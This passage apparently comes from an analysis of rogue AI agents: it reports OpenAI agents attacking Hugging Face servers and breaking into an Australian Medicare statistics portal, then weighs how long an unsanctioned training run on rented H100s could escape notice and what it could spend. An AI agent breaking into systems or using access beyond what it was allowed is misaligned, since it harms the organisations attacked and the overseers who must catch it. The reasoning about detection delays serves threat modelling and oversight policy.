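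OpenAI was running these agents on its own computers and had security staff on call, yet it took 11 days from the start of the attack to link it to the agents. The staff who saw the June alert knew which agents had caused it but misjudged it. They were running a hacking test, in which some suspicious behaviour is expected. Training runs on rented chips would be just as easy to mistake for normal work, and they would probably trigger fewer alerts.

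### The Medicare portal

The other case took longer. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The agent retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

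OpenAI discovered the break-in during a review it began after the July attacks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, uses for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September and rated the incident low-impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

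The agency's staff at first treated the email mainly as a report of a flaw in their software. This was sensible, but it meant the people responsible for AI safety were among the last to know. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed its warning to establish more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

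The table shows how much of the million dollars a project could spend during delays of this length. At the October price, a block of 500 H100s costs about $32,900 a day, and 42 cost about $2,760.

| Delay | What happened in that time | Spent on 500 H100s | Spent on 42 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | Hugging Face attack began; OpenAI realised its agents were responsible | $362,000 | $30,000 |
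| 55 days | Medicare breach; OpenAI had recorded it | all of it | $152,000 |
| 84 days | Medicare breach; OpenAI told Services Australia | all of it | $232,000 |

A fast project would have finished before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, while a year-long one would still have had most of its money left to spend. The project's speed therefore matters as much as the chance that somebody eventually notices it.

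These cases may make detection look too easy, because the victim of a break-in has a reason to investigate, as Hugging Face did in defending its own servers. A training run on properly rented machines harms nobody while it is running, so no outsider would complain. On the other hand, OpenAI was searching through billions of agent runs, while a cloud company that suspected one customer would need to examine only that customer.

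Companies are also looking harder than they did in June. According to Information Age, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, over half the scenario's entire budget, on about 7,000 GPUs to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations. The Australian government is considering a legal duty to report AI-related security incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome. Such a duty would shorten the delay between a company's discovery and its warning, which was at least 29 days in the Medicare case, but it would not shorten the weeks before the company itself knew.
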